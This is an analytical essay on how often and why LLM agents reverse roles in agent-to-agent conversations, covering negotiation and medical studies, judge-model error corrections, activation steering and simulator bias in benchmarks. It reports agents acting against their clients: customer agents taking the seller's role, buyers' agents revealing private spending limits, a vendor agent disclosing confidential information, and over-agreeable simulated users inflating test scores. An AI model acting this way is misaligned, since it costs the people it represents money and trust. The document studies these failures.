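A car sale in the echoing study is less clear. The sales agent offered a Toyota RAV4 for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) replied, "I can include the backup camera for you", and put the total at $35,000. The sales agent agreed. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as echoing, and the test gives the same result, because only the dealer can include a camera. But the customer agent also got $1,000 off the combined price. If it had written "Can you include the camera for $35,000?", that would have been an ordinary counter-offer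 and might have got the same deal.

A bad deal also doesn't prove that an agent lost its role. Shekkizhar and colleagues count a customer agent (Claude Sonnet 4) as keeping its role even though it called $170 a night rather expensive and then accepted $175 with breakfast. Another customer agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) booked a room for $140 with breakfast and late checkout, under the name John Smith. When the hotel agent confirmed the booking, the customer agent answered, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and said it looked forward to welcoming the hotel agent to the hotel. If both customer agents had the $150 limit in the printed prompt, the first overspent by $25 without losing its role, and the second had booked at $10 under the limit before it lost its role.

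A buyer that drafts a contract for the seller to sign keeps its role as long as the contract has the seller supplying the goods. Suppose a furniture supplier's agent says, "Send me your terms," and the buyer's agent writes, "The Supplier will deliver 500 chairs by 3 May at $40 each. Please sign if you agree." If the buyer writes "We will deliver 500 chairs" instead, it has reversed roles. The proposal to sell lithium-ion cells, which opened with "Great news—we can meet your requirements," was also a role reversal.

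Patients can also suggest diagnoses. Suppose a doctor's agent asks, "How long have you had the headaches?" and the patient's agent says, "About two weeks. Could it be migraine? My mother gets them." The patient has answered the question and added a guess based on family history, which the patient knows better than the doctor does, but the doctor still has to decide on the diagnosis.

In one recorded consultation, a patient agent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) told the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like", and cited "your home blood sugar readings", although the readings were the patient's own. The doctor agent thanked it for the details and carried on. Shekkizhar and colleagues point to the clinical vocabulary as a sign of role reversal, though they acknowledge that in advisory conversations, legitimate sharing of knowledge can look like crossing a role boundary. A well-informed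 patient might use the same terms. The pronouns are stronger evidence, because the patient agent could have expressed much the same medical opinion from the patient's side by saying, "My readings are high, so maybe my diabetes isn't well controlled."

Suppose a tutor agent asks, "What is three-quarters of 20?" and the student agent doesn't know. The tutor says, "A quarter is 5, so three-quarters is 15. What is three-quarters of 40?" Although the tutor answers a question meant for the student, this is not a role reversal, because the answer shows the tutor's knowledge, helps the student learn and leads to another question. If the tutor had written "What is three-quarters of 20? 15. Well done!" in a single turn, it would have been praising the student for an answer the tutor gave, which is speaker misattribution. It would have been a role reversal if the tutor had said, "Is it 15? I always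 get these wrong."

Finally, suppose a bicycle shop's agent asks, "Would you like the blue bike for $300?" The customer's agent replies, "I can sell it to you for $280." The shop's agent says, "Deal. Where do I send the money?" and pays. The shop has bought its own bike from a customer who doesn't own it, and neither agent returns to its assigned role. The test finds two role reversals, but this result depends on treating the assigned roles as the correct ones.

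### Whose standard decides

Someone could deny that anything went wrong in the bicycle sale, because the agents took turns properly, produced matching pairs and understood each other. The argument would go like this:

1. A party's role in a conversation consists of the turns it produces and the way the other party treats it.
2. The customer's agent produced a seller's turns, and the shop's agent treated it as the seller.
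3. A change of roles is an error only if someone in the conversation treats it as one, for example through repair ("Wait, aren't you the customer?").
4. Neither agent did so. They therefore changed roles without making an error.

The opposing argument starts from the people outside the conversation:

1. An agent that acts for someone has the role which that person, or whoever deployed the agent, gave it.
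2. Two agents cannot change these roles by agreeing between themselves, because the people they act for had no say.
3. An agent makes an error if it produces turns that belong to its partner's assigned role.
4. Both agents did so. They therefore both made errors.

Conversation analysts such as ten Have and Schegloff support the first argument's view of roles, but its premise about repair is much weaker. If two people agree to meet "on the 5th" while thinking of different months, they have made a mistake even if neither notices at the time. A lack of repair shows only that nobody noticed the mistake, or that anyone who did chose not to mention it.

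The opposing argument also has limits, because prompts are brief, as Shanahan and colleagues observe, and rarely specify everything about a role. The hotel prompt that Shekkizhar and colleagues print doesn't include a name for the guest, so a customer agent that calls itself John Smith is adding to its role, not abandoning it. People with the authority to change the roles may also do so partway through a conversation. If a language learner tells a tutor agent, "Now you be the customer and I'll be the waiter," both parties swap roles and nothing has gone wrong. And if two chatbots are improvising a story with no fixed parts, their roles may consist only of how they treat each other.

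The bicycle sale is different because the shop's owner has paid $280 for a bike the shop already owned. When agents act for other people, their instructions determine which roles they should play, and how they talk to and treat each other shows which roles they are playing. A role reversal is a mismatch between the roles they should play and the roles they are playing. The first argument is still partly right, because an observer has to study the turns to find out what role an agent is playing.

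Researchers use different standards depending on what they want the agents for. The table shows how each would probably treat the bicycle sale.

| Kind of study | What sets the standard | Probable verdict on the bicycle sale |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation analysis | How the parties treat each other | A change of roles, with no trouble that either party shows |
| Negotiation between agents (Shekkizhar and colleagues) | The identity in each agent's system prompt | Echoing by the customer's agent, which left its role first |
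| Simulated dialogues as data (*SPASM*) | The assigned role, applied to every message | One conversation with echoing |
| Simulated users for testing assistants (Kantharuban and Mueller) | How real users behave, and how often an assistant succeeds with them | An error by the simulated customer, which spoils the test of the shop's agent |

Shekkizhar and colleagues told their human reviewers to look for role abandonment and to disregard the outcome of the negotiation, what the agents knew and any requirements they made up. Agreement and compromise did not count as failures. By this standard, the RAV4 deal counts as a failure even though the sales agent accepted it. *SPASM* similarly flags a whole conversation for a single message in the partner's role. Its two human annotators agreed on 92% of 200 conversations. Yet in sets where people found no role reversals, a judge model flagged between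 3% and 24% of conversations, so borderline cases can have a large effect on a low rate.

Simulated users are held to the most unusual standard, because they should make some mistakes. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulated customers with human customers in 483 sessions with an airline or retail support agent. Among the failures that could be classified, the customer was at fault in 21% of those with human customers, but in only 9% of those where Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona. By this standard, the model was too reliable a customer. A purchasing agent can hardly be too reliable in the same sense, because its client gains nothing from realistic mistakes.

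Kantharuban and Mueller also group their errors differently. Their category for identity failures includes simulated customers that mistake themselves for the assistant, but it also includes one that told a retail agent to act as a Linux terminal and then asked for a biography of a figure skater. That customer abandoned its role but didn't take on the retail agent's. A rate for this category therefore can't be compared with an echoing rate. Comparing two echoing rates can also miss large differences in severity when each conversation counts once. The bicycle sale and the late remark to Mr. Smith would each add one to the total, although only the sale cost anybody money.

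## How often agents take the other party's role

How often agents reverse roles varies widely between models. The most thorough measurements come from the echoing study, where a judge model found role reversal in about 5% of conversations with some models and about 70% with others. Shekkizhar and colleagues published the study in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They used models released in 2024 and 2025, most of which now have stronger successors.

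### Sixty-six pairings

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 22 customer agents against three seller agents, for a total of 66 pairings. Some of the 22 are the same model at different settings, such as low and high reasoning effort. The sellers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pairs negotiated over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and also played patients and doctors.

The agents' private goals conflicted only in part. The hotel customer scored higher for a low price and for extras such as breakfast, while the hotel agent earned a tenth of a point per dollar of profit and one point per extra sold. A room with breakfast at a fair price could therefore suit both.

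The study covers more than 2,500 conversations and 250,000 model calls, with at least ten runs per pairing. Ten runs of each pairing in each of the four domains would make 2,640 conversations, close to the total. If the runs were divided this way, each customer agent had about 30 conversations per domain. With a sample that small, 6 reversals in 30 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 39%. Rates that pool several settings of one model are more precise.

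GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and reported whether an agent had reversed roles, which agent, and which message first showed it. A single message was enough to count as a reversal. The table groups the results by the model that played the customer or patient.

| Model | Hotels, cars and supplies | Medical consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
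| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Differed by about 43 points between domains | 15–18% (range for Gemini 2.5 models) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Differed by about 43 points between domains | None found |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the domain | None found |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | None found |
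| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the domain | 2% |

Neither a model's size nor its general ability predicts these rates well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reversed roles far less often in commercial conversations than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The domain also affects the rates greatly for some models and hardly at all for others. Most models reversed roles least often in supply-chain negotiations, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because both agents represent businesses.

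More reasoning effort made little difference to how often agents took the other party's role. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it replies, and developers can often set how much effort it spends on them. The average rate was 32.7% at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high. Models without reasoning averaged 37.7%, but that gap is harder to interpret than the comparison across effort levels because the groups with and without reasoning contain different models. Some models can be in only one group, such as GPT-4o in the group without reasoning and o3 in the group with it.

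The low rates in medical consultations are less certain than the commercial rates because human reviewers checked the judge only on commercial conversations. In medical ones, the judge may have missed reversals or flagged ordinary talk, since a patient discussing test results can sound like a doctor. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps both agents keep their roles, but Llama 3.1 8B reversed roles more often as a patient than as a customer. Its 30% rate as a patient may represent only about nine conversations with reversals, so the true rate could be between about 15% and 50%.

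### Customers and sellers

In all three commercial domains, the judge attributed more of the reversals to customer agents than to seller agents. The comparison is uneven, though, because twenty-two agents played the customer, including several that reversed roles very often, and only three played the seller. Shekkizhar and colleagues chose those three partly because they considered them unlikely to echo.

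The assigned role probably matters too. GPT-4o was one of the three supposedly reliable sellers, yet when it played the customer in car sales, the judge found reversals in 58% of conversations. A proper test would have every model play both roles against the same partners. Shekkizhar and colleagues estimate that pairing all 22 agents with each other would have taken about two million model calls, eight times as many as they made.

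### The conversations nobody judged

A commercial conversation counted as complete if it ended in a transaction, such as a booking or a signed contract. That happened in 93.2% of runs. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that completion rates hide role reversal. Their examples show that an agent can reverse roles and still complete a deal, but the judge read only completed conversations, so the study cannot show whether reversal makes a deal more or less likely.

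Suppose there were 1,000 conversations, of which 932 ended in a deal, and the judge found reversals in 33% of those, or 308. The other 68 conversations could all contain reversals, or none of them could:

| | If all 68 unfinished conversations had a reversal | If none of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Deals among conversations with a reversal | 308 of 376 (82%) | 308 of 308 (100%) |
| Deals among conversations without one | 624 of 624 (100%) | 624 of 692 (90%) |

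Reversal would seem to prevent deals in the first case and to help produce them in the second. Both cases fit the published figures. The missing conversations have less effect on the overall rate of reversal, which would be 38% in the first case and 31% in the second.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model sometimes flags conversations in which both agents kept their roles, and sometimes misses real reversals. To find out how often, Shekkizhar and colleagues asked other AI researchers to label a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's labels. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91.1% of them. The paper puts the sample at 150 conversations, but its percentages fit 90, with 15 flagged and 15 unflagged conversations from each commercial domain:

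| | Reviewers found a reversal | Reviewers found none |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flagged it (45) | 39 | 6 |
| The judge did not flag it (45) | 2 | 43 |

So about 87% of the flagged conversations had a real reversal, as did about 4% of the unflagged ones. If the judge flags a share $q$ of all conversations, the estimated true rate $r$ is

$$r = q \cdot \frac{39}{45} + (1-q) \cdot \frac{2}{45}$$

For $q = 33\%$, this gives 28.6% from the flagged conversations and 3.0% from the others, or about 32% in total. The correction lowers a rate of 70% to 62% and raises a rate of 5% to 8.6%. Low rates rise because nearly all the conversations are then unflagged, so even a small share of misses among them can outnumber the false flags.

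There is a more familiar correction, but it fails here. It uses the share of real reversals that the judge caught (39 of 41) and the share of sound conversations that it passed (43 of 49):

$$r = \frac{q + \frac{43}{49} - 1}{\frac{39}{41} + \frac{43}{49} - 1}$$

At $q = 5\%$, the formula gives about −9%, which is impossible. It is valid only for a random sample of conversations, but half of the conversations in this sample were chosen because they had been flagged. For the same reason, the paper's figure of 95.1% for the share of reversals the judge caught is too high for models that rarely reverse roles. If the judge flags 5% of a model's conversations and misses reversals in 4% of the rest, it catches only about half of the reversals.

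The corrected low rates are rough. The judge's two misses in 45 conversations are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.5% and 15%, so a model with an observed rate of 5% could have a true rate between about 5% and 19%. The calculation also assumes that the judge errs equally often on every model. When a model rarely reverses roles, there are probably fewer reversals for the judge to miss, so the true rate is more likely to be near the bottom of that range.

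GPT-4o's rates differ less between domains when each domain is corrected separately. Reviewers rejected three of the 15 flags in car sales and one of 15 in supply chains. The corrections change GPT-4o's rate from 58% to about 46% for car sales, from 25% to 27% for hotels and from 17% to 21% for supply chains. The gap between the highest and lowest rates falls from 41 points to about 25. These corrections rest on 30 conversations per domain, so they mainly show that part of the difference between domains could come from the judge's errors.

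Changing the judge model has a larger effect. On a sample of 100 conversations from each domain, GPT-4o flagged 28.0%, GPT-120B 38.3%, Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that GPT-4o was conservative and that the true rates may be higher than they reported. But where the reported rates were high, their human reviewers rejected more of GPT-4o's flags than they added, which suggests that the true rates there are lower. The human reviews are the better standard, because a model that flags more conversations may just be flagging more of them wrongly. However, the reviewers used the same instructions as the judge, so their agreement with it doesn't show that the instructions set the right criteria.

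The study's large differences are therefore more reliable than its exact rates. No plausible correction would bring Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate down to GPT-5's. The five-point gap between models with and without reasoning is less certain because it is much smaller than the gap between judges.

### From turns to conversations

Role confusion in dialogue models is older than today's chat assistants. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2022) studied BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, which they had further trained on two-character conversations from a fantasy game. In one example set in a barn, the model was playing a guest who met a thief, but it said, "I am your thief! I am here to steal from you!"

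Crowdworkers played the other character in about 100 conversations per model and marked every reply that implied the model had mistaken its identity. Shuster and colleagues also report rates for human players:

| Speaker | Turns with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, reading the last 128 tokens | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| BlenderBot, reading the last 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% |
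| Human players | 1.34% | 5.0% |

The original model's input was limited to the last 128 tokens, so its character's description could be cut off as the conversation grew. The version that always kept the description in its input did no better.

The two columns look very different because a conversation offers many chances to make a mistake. If each turn has the same chance $h$ of an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ turns is

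$$1-(1-h)^n$$

The game conversations in the training data average about 13 turns, or about 6.5 per speaker. If the chance of an error on each turn is $h = 0.0645$, the chance that a speaker makes no errors in $n = 6.5$ turns is $0.9355^{6.5} \approx 0.648$. The chance of at least one error is therefore 35.2%, compared with an observed rate of 35.1%.

The match is closer than it should be. The published percentages for this model fit 50 mistaken turns out of 775, spread over 34 of 97 conversations, so the model had about eight turns per conversation in the test. With $n = 8$, the formula gives 41%, compared with the observed 35%, so the errors were somewhat bunched, with several in some conversations and none in most. For human players, the formula gives 8.4% with 6.5 turns, but the observed figure is 5.0%, so their errors seem to have been bunched too. Perhaps a few players misunderstood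 which role they had and kept making the same mistake.

The length of conversations matters when comparing rates. By the formula, an agent with a 5% chance of reversing roles in each turn would do so at least once in 23% of five-turn conversations and 64% of 20-turn conversations. The formula would be less reliable for the echoing study, because reversals there usually began late in the conversation, so the chance per turn was not constant.

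Mistaken identity also includes errors other than role reversal. Shuster and colleagues classified a sample of a baseline model's errors, and their percentages fit a total of 26 errors. In 15 of these, the model treated its partner as the character the model was playing, as when a model playing a guest addresses the thief as "guest". In none did the model simply identify itself as somebody else, though two mixed the two characters together. In a second baseline, which used a different method to choose words, the model identified itself as somebody else in 3 of 23 errors. BlenderBot's rate of actual role reversal was therefore probably well below 6.45% of turns.

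### Flips in the CAMEL conversations

CAMEL's developers described role flipping among GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in 2023 but didn't measure how common it was. Das and colleagues measured it in 2024 by searching for message labels. CAMEL's "user" agents were supposed to label their messages "Instruction:" and its "assistant" agents "Solution:". A message counted as a flip if it contained only the partner's label. By this measure, 2.94% of conversations had a flip.

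Flips were rare in the first six messages, and conversations with flips averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 overall. All the flips came from the user agent. CAMEL's developers had attributed flips mostly to the assistant, but they also ended any conversation in which the assistant gave the user an instruction, so the conversations that Das and colleagues searched may have offered few chances to find a flip by the assistant.

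Many flips followed an interruption, meaning a message with neither label, such as an apology or empty praise. Interruptions occurred in 26.12% of conversations, and 8.22% of those conversations also had a flip. The flip rate in conversations without interruptions works out at about 1.1%. The interruption came first in 88.8% of conversations that had both. Das and colleagues suggest that interruptions trigger flips by confusing the user agent. That is plausible, but longer conversations have more room for both, so length may explain part of the association.

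The rate also varied up to tenfold with the occupation that the user agent played. In one comparison, web developers and accountants were at opposite extremes. Das and colleagues found that differences in conversation length did not explain the variation. Each occupation appeared in 500 conversations, so at the overall rate it would have about 15 flips. With so few flips, the highest observed rate among CAMEL's 50 occupations would typically be three or four times the lowest by chance, even if the underlying rates were all the same. A tenfold difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of occupations is less reliable.

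Searching for labels took little effort and was consistent, but it could miss real flips and count false ones. It would miss a user agent that wrote "Instruction: I will now enter the expenses for you", although that agent had started doing the assistant's job. It would also count a flip when an agent copied the wrong label onto an otherwise suitable message.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The lowest published figure comes from Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. In the latest version, they attribute 1.5% of failures to agents disobeying their assigned roles. This is a share of failures, not runs, because the shares of the 14 kinds of failure add up to 100%. If every run had two failures, and no run had more than one case of role disobedience, about 3% of runs would have such a case. The category also includes agents that leave their roles without taking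 their partner's.

| Study | What counts | Out of what | Who or what decides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuster and colleagues | Any mistaken identity | Model turns | The human player | 6.45% |
| Das and colleagues | The partner's label on a message | Conversations | A text search | 2.94% |
| Cemri and colleagues | Disobeying a role | Failures | Labels from a failure taxonomy | 1.5% |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Language or decisions that fit the partner's role | Completed conversations | A judge model | 5–70% |

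The figures in the last column are not enough to conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its role far better in 2023 than Gemini 2.5 Flash did in 2025. The text search used on the CAMEL conversations would find nothing in the Room 103 conversation, because hotel agents and their customers don't write "Instruction:" or "Solution:". A judge model could find many more flips in the CAMEL conversations than the search did, or it could dismiss some as mislabelled messages.

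The tasks differ as well. CAMEL's agents cooperated on a task and followed a strict format that reminded them of their roles in every message. The hotel customer had to bargain in free text with an agent that had a different goal. In the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, agents worked towards a shared goal, so an analyst that did some of the coding might do no harm, but a buyer that starts acting as the seller could cost its client money.

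Even studies that share a definition may not have comparable rates. *SPASM* uses the echoing study's definition, and people checked its labels, but its rates depended heavily on how the program assembled each agent's history. A fair comparison between models would need the same tasks, message format, conversation length and judge. The echoing study comes fairly close to meeting these conditions for the models that played the customer, so comparing those models is more informative than any comparison between studies in the table.

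### Models released in 2026

No published study appears to have measured how often the leading models of 2026 reverse roles when they talk to each other. The closest is a follow-up to the echoing study by Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier paper. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* examined more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The paper lists 20 kinds of failure, which do not include role reversal.

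This is some evidence that role reversal has become rarer. The runs included 180 contract negotiations, mostly between buyers and sellers, where the older models reversed roles most often. If a third of these negotiations had contained a reversal, there would have been about 60 cases, and researchers who had already studied echoing would probably have noticed them. GPT-5 also had low rates in the earlier study, so some models were already fairly good at keeping their roles in 2025.

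The evidence is weak, however, because Shekkizhar and colleagues did not set out to count reversals in the 2026 runs. They relied largely on automated tagging, which they acknowledge may have missed failures, and they make claims about which failures occur but not how often. They also changed how the agents communicate. Agents now send messages with one tool and can wait for replies with another, so a partner's words can arrive as the result of a tool call. Any improvement could therefore come from the message format as well as the models.

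The 2026 agents also failed their clients in other ways. Buyers' agents often revealed their private spending rules to sellers. One shopping agent gave up on a purchase because the merchant said the item would be back in 18 days, even though the agent had noticed a warehouse record showing units in stock. In a dispute over a failed service, both sides filed a matching $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause. A buyer's agent that reveals how much it may spend is still speaking as a buyer, so a judge looking for echoing would have no reason to flag it.

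## Why models slide into the answering and helping role

A common explanation for role reversal is that developers train chat models to be helpers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this prepares a model badly for playing a customer, because in ordinary use the model takes the side of the business and a human takes the side of the customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, make a similar case about models that play the human side of a chat. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

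1. Post-training rewards a model for good assistant turns.
2. Most assistant turns are second parts, such as answers and fulfilled requests.
3. A prompt to play the other side adds an instruction but leaves the habit in place.
4. So when the instruction has too little effect, the agent goes back to answering and helping.

A hotel clerk answers questions and offers help much as an assistant does, so a customer agent that goes back to helping will sound like a clerk.

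### What post-training rewards

Post-training rewards assistant turns almost by definition. Shekkizhar and colleagues make the stronger claim that service roles dominate the training data, but they give no figures for this.

Naous and colleagues trained models to write users' messages and found that those that started from a base model (one without post-training) learned to do it better than those that started from an assistant. The larger of two assistants was the worse starting point. After training, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 27.25, compared with 18.45 for the smaller one.

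But post-training had not erased the assistants' ability to predict what users write. Before this extra training, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B predicted real users' messages better than the base version did, with a perplexity of 21.4 against 48.1. The base version may have done worse only because it was unfamiliar with the chat format.

There is fairly good evidence that most assistant turns are second parts. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* used a judge model to sort almost 100,000 real chatbot conversations by what the user wanted. Greetings and chitchat made up 8%, and another 7% were unclear or fitted no category. In the remaining 84% or so, the user wanted something such as information, computer code or an edited text. Requests like these are first parts, so the assistant was expected to reply with a second part.

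However, assistants also produce first parts. "Is there anything else I can assist you with today", which gave away the customer agent in the Room 103 conversation, is an offer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers asked more questions than human ones, whereas a habit of only answering would lead them to ask fewer. *ISE* (2026), a method for generating practice conversations for agents that operate computers, instructs its simulated users to provide information rather than request it, to counter assistant-like behaviour.

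"Helping" describes the habit better than "answering". Like a hotel clerk, an assistant answers questions, offers things, checks details and asks what the other person needs.

### Whether a prompt can override the habit

Naous and colleagues tested whether models playing a user stay in that role when the assistant asks them to answer their own question. The simulated user first asked a multiple-choice question, such as which nickname belonged to the monster that the beauty loved. GPT-4o, playing the assistant, replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. If the simulated user tried to answer in its next message, that counted as leaving the role.

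Across 2,000 questions, four models instructed to act as a user sometimes answered their own questions. GPT-4o did so 61% of the time, Llama 3 8B 37%, Llama 3.2 1B 22% and GPT-4o mini 20%.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a prompt does not remove the habit of answering, but the test is strict. The assistant's request calls for an answer, and a person might well reply "Is it the beast?", which would count as a failure. Naous and colleagues do not report how often real people would fail.

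Prompts can also be unclear. In the hotel experiment, the customer agent's instructions included "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and mentioned a commission, both of which suit a hotel clerk better than a guest. Every model that played the customer got these instructions, so the wording can't explain why some models reversed roles much more often than others. But it may have made reversals more common overall, and an agent that starts assigning rooms after reading it may be following its prompt.

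Shekkizhar and colleagues also looked at the reasoning some customer agents wrote before replying. After a booking, one agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote that the offer was "safely tucked away in my system" and that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway". It planned a polite thank-you and then "the next task". The agent that confused its client with the hotel in its Wi-Fi message planned to pass on the details "to keep things flowing". In both cases, "the user" seems to include the hotel agent, and the customer agent is preparing to serve it.

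Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that cooperative instincts override the assigned role. The traces fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Customer agents had a tool for storing offers, so the remark about tucking one away may have been accurate. In a trace they link to a purchasing agent's sales proposal, o3 names the right role: "As a customer agent, I want to ensure our conversation feels natural." It then plans a friendly inquiry to suppliers, which is what a buyer should send. The printed part of the trace doesn't show why the buyer began acting as a seller.

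They also warn that traces often seemed to justify decisions the model had already made, and that models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role. The traces are therefore better evidence of how the agents described their situation than of what caused the reversals.

### A "user" direction inside the model

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, then push the model along it while it writes, which is called steering. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* applies this method to the user's role, mainly in a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The researchers found the direction as follows:

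1. They drew 30 real conversations from each of 24 categories, for a total of 720.
2. The model wrote six short reflections on each conversation, three from the user's perspective and three from the assistant's, with a differently worded prompt for each of the three.
3. A judge model discarded reflections that failed to represent the assigned perspective.
4. The researchers recorded the activations at the first token of each remaining reflection and subtracted the assistant's from the user's.

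The average difference is the user role vector. At layer $\ell$, for $N$ conversations, it is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (u_i - a_i)$$

where $u_i$ and $a_i$ are that layer's activations for the user's and the assistant's reflections on conversation $i$. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its subject should largely cancel out and leave the difference between the roles.

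To steer the model, the researchers added this direction to the activations at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \, \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\ell}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\ell} \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the push is 30% as long as the activation itself.

They then gave the model 100 goals and had it write a request to an assistant for each, without telling it to act like a user. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how little information they revealed at once. Unsteered requests averaged 1.51. Steering towards the user at layer 11 raised the average to 3.76, and steering the other way lowered it to 1.05. The effect was strongest at layers 11 to 13. The top score was nearer 3.4 in other runs in the paper's appendix, but when thirty people rated a sample of requests, their scores also rose, from 2.23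 to 3.77.

One goal was to assemble flat-pack furniture. The model asked for help in two short sentences when it was steered towards the user role. When it was steered towards the assistant role, it asked the assistant to lay out the parts, check them against the diagram, use the pre-drilled holes and tighten the fasteners at the end. Its request had become the instructions that the assistant should have written in reply.

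The researchers also extracted directions for 20 assistant-like traits. Most pointed away from the user direction, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", although the overlaps were modest. A few, including "patient" and "deferential", pointed toward the user direction.

This supports the idea that, inside the model, helping conflicts with playing the user. But it is mostly evidence about style, since all three versions of the furniture message were still requests.

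Steering also made some behaviour less realistic. In a tutoring test, the model played a confused maths student, and the researchers compared its messages with those of real students:

| Messages that contain | Real students | Unsteered model | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
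| A question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The study reports that steering exaggerated instructed behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users. This figure is about the average gap between the last column and the real students. But the unsteered model already exceeded the students by about 7 points, mainly because it asked twice as many questions, so steering added about 11 points. Steering also brought the rate of misunderstandings much closer to the human rate.

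A related experiment tested whether the model could predict when a real user would give up on a conversation. The strongest steering raised the share of conversations in which it predicted an early exit from 48% to 67%, but even at the best setting, it picked the right turn only 5.9% of the time. In conversations where the user's goal was met, the rate of predicted early exits also rose, from 27% to 56%. Steering made the model less persistent in general, with little sign that it had learned what makes people leave.

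The user signal also weakened as conversations went on. The researchers tracked it through 95 simulated conversations under four prompts, and it declined under every prompt, as would be expected if the instruction to play a user gradually lost its effect. However, they did not count role reversals, so it is not known whether these occurred where the signal was weakest.

The same study suggests that prompts can have more effect than the argument implies. In the tutoring test, a detailed profile of the student raised the similarity to real conversations from 2.57 to 3.43 on a five-point scale. The strongest steering without a profile raised it only from 2.61 to 2.73. A prompt that describes how a particular person writes and works seems to change a model's behaviour considerably, even if "act as a confused student" does not.

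### The default assistant and its rivals

*The Assistant Axis* compares the default assistant with 275 characters, from editors and gamers to oracles and ghosts. The researchers recorded activations while three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, played each character. In every model, the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The assistant itself was almost at the end of this axis, but nearer the middle on the other main dimensions.

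Models prompted to play a role often kept their default identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. For this test, the researchers had chosen roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because models tended to play them without giving up their identity as an AI. The role of a customer who wants a low price may be further from the assistant and so easier to keep separate, or it may be harder to sustain.

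The study suggests that the habit does not come entirely from post-training. When the researchers steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis and had them complete "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant. So the models had already learned about helpful people from ordinary text, and post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from them. This may help explain why a model playing a customer slides into the role of a clerk, who is also a helpful professional.

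The direction of drift is harder to reconcile with the argument. When models drifted, they moved away from the assistant role, and the researchers conclude that post-training ties models to that role only loosely. If the tie is too weak to keep a model in its default role, it is not obvious why it would be strong enough to pull a customer agent out of an assigned one.

The partner's latest message may account for much of the slide into helping. It predicted a model's position on the axis well, but not how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Practical questions and clearly defined tasks kept models near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures moved them away. Booking a hotel room mostly involves practical questions, so each message from the hotel could draw the customer agent back towards helping. This is a guess, because the researchers tracked drift in coding,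 writing, therapy-like and philosophical conversations, not in negotiations.

### How helpful simulators inflate test scores

A simulated customer that helps too much makes a customer-service agent look better than it is. A real customer who wants to return a jacket might write "hi need to return something", and the agent must find out who they are, which order they mean and what went wrong. A simulated customer may give its name, the order number and the reason in its first message, so the agent completes the return without showing that it could get this information from a person.

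Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the effect on τ-bench, a test with 165 airline and retail tasks. They replaced its simulated customers with 451 people and kept the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time.

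The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and less likely to complain. About 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) likewise attributes simulators' over-agreeableness to the language models behind them. A simulator can behave this way without reversing roles, so it could inflate scores without a judge flagging it for echoing.

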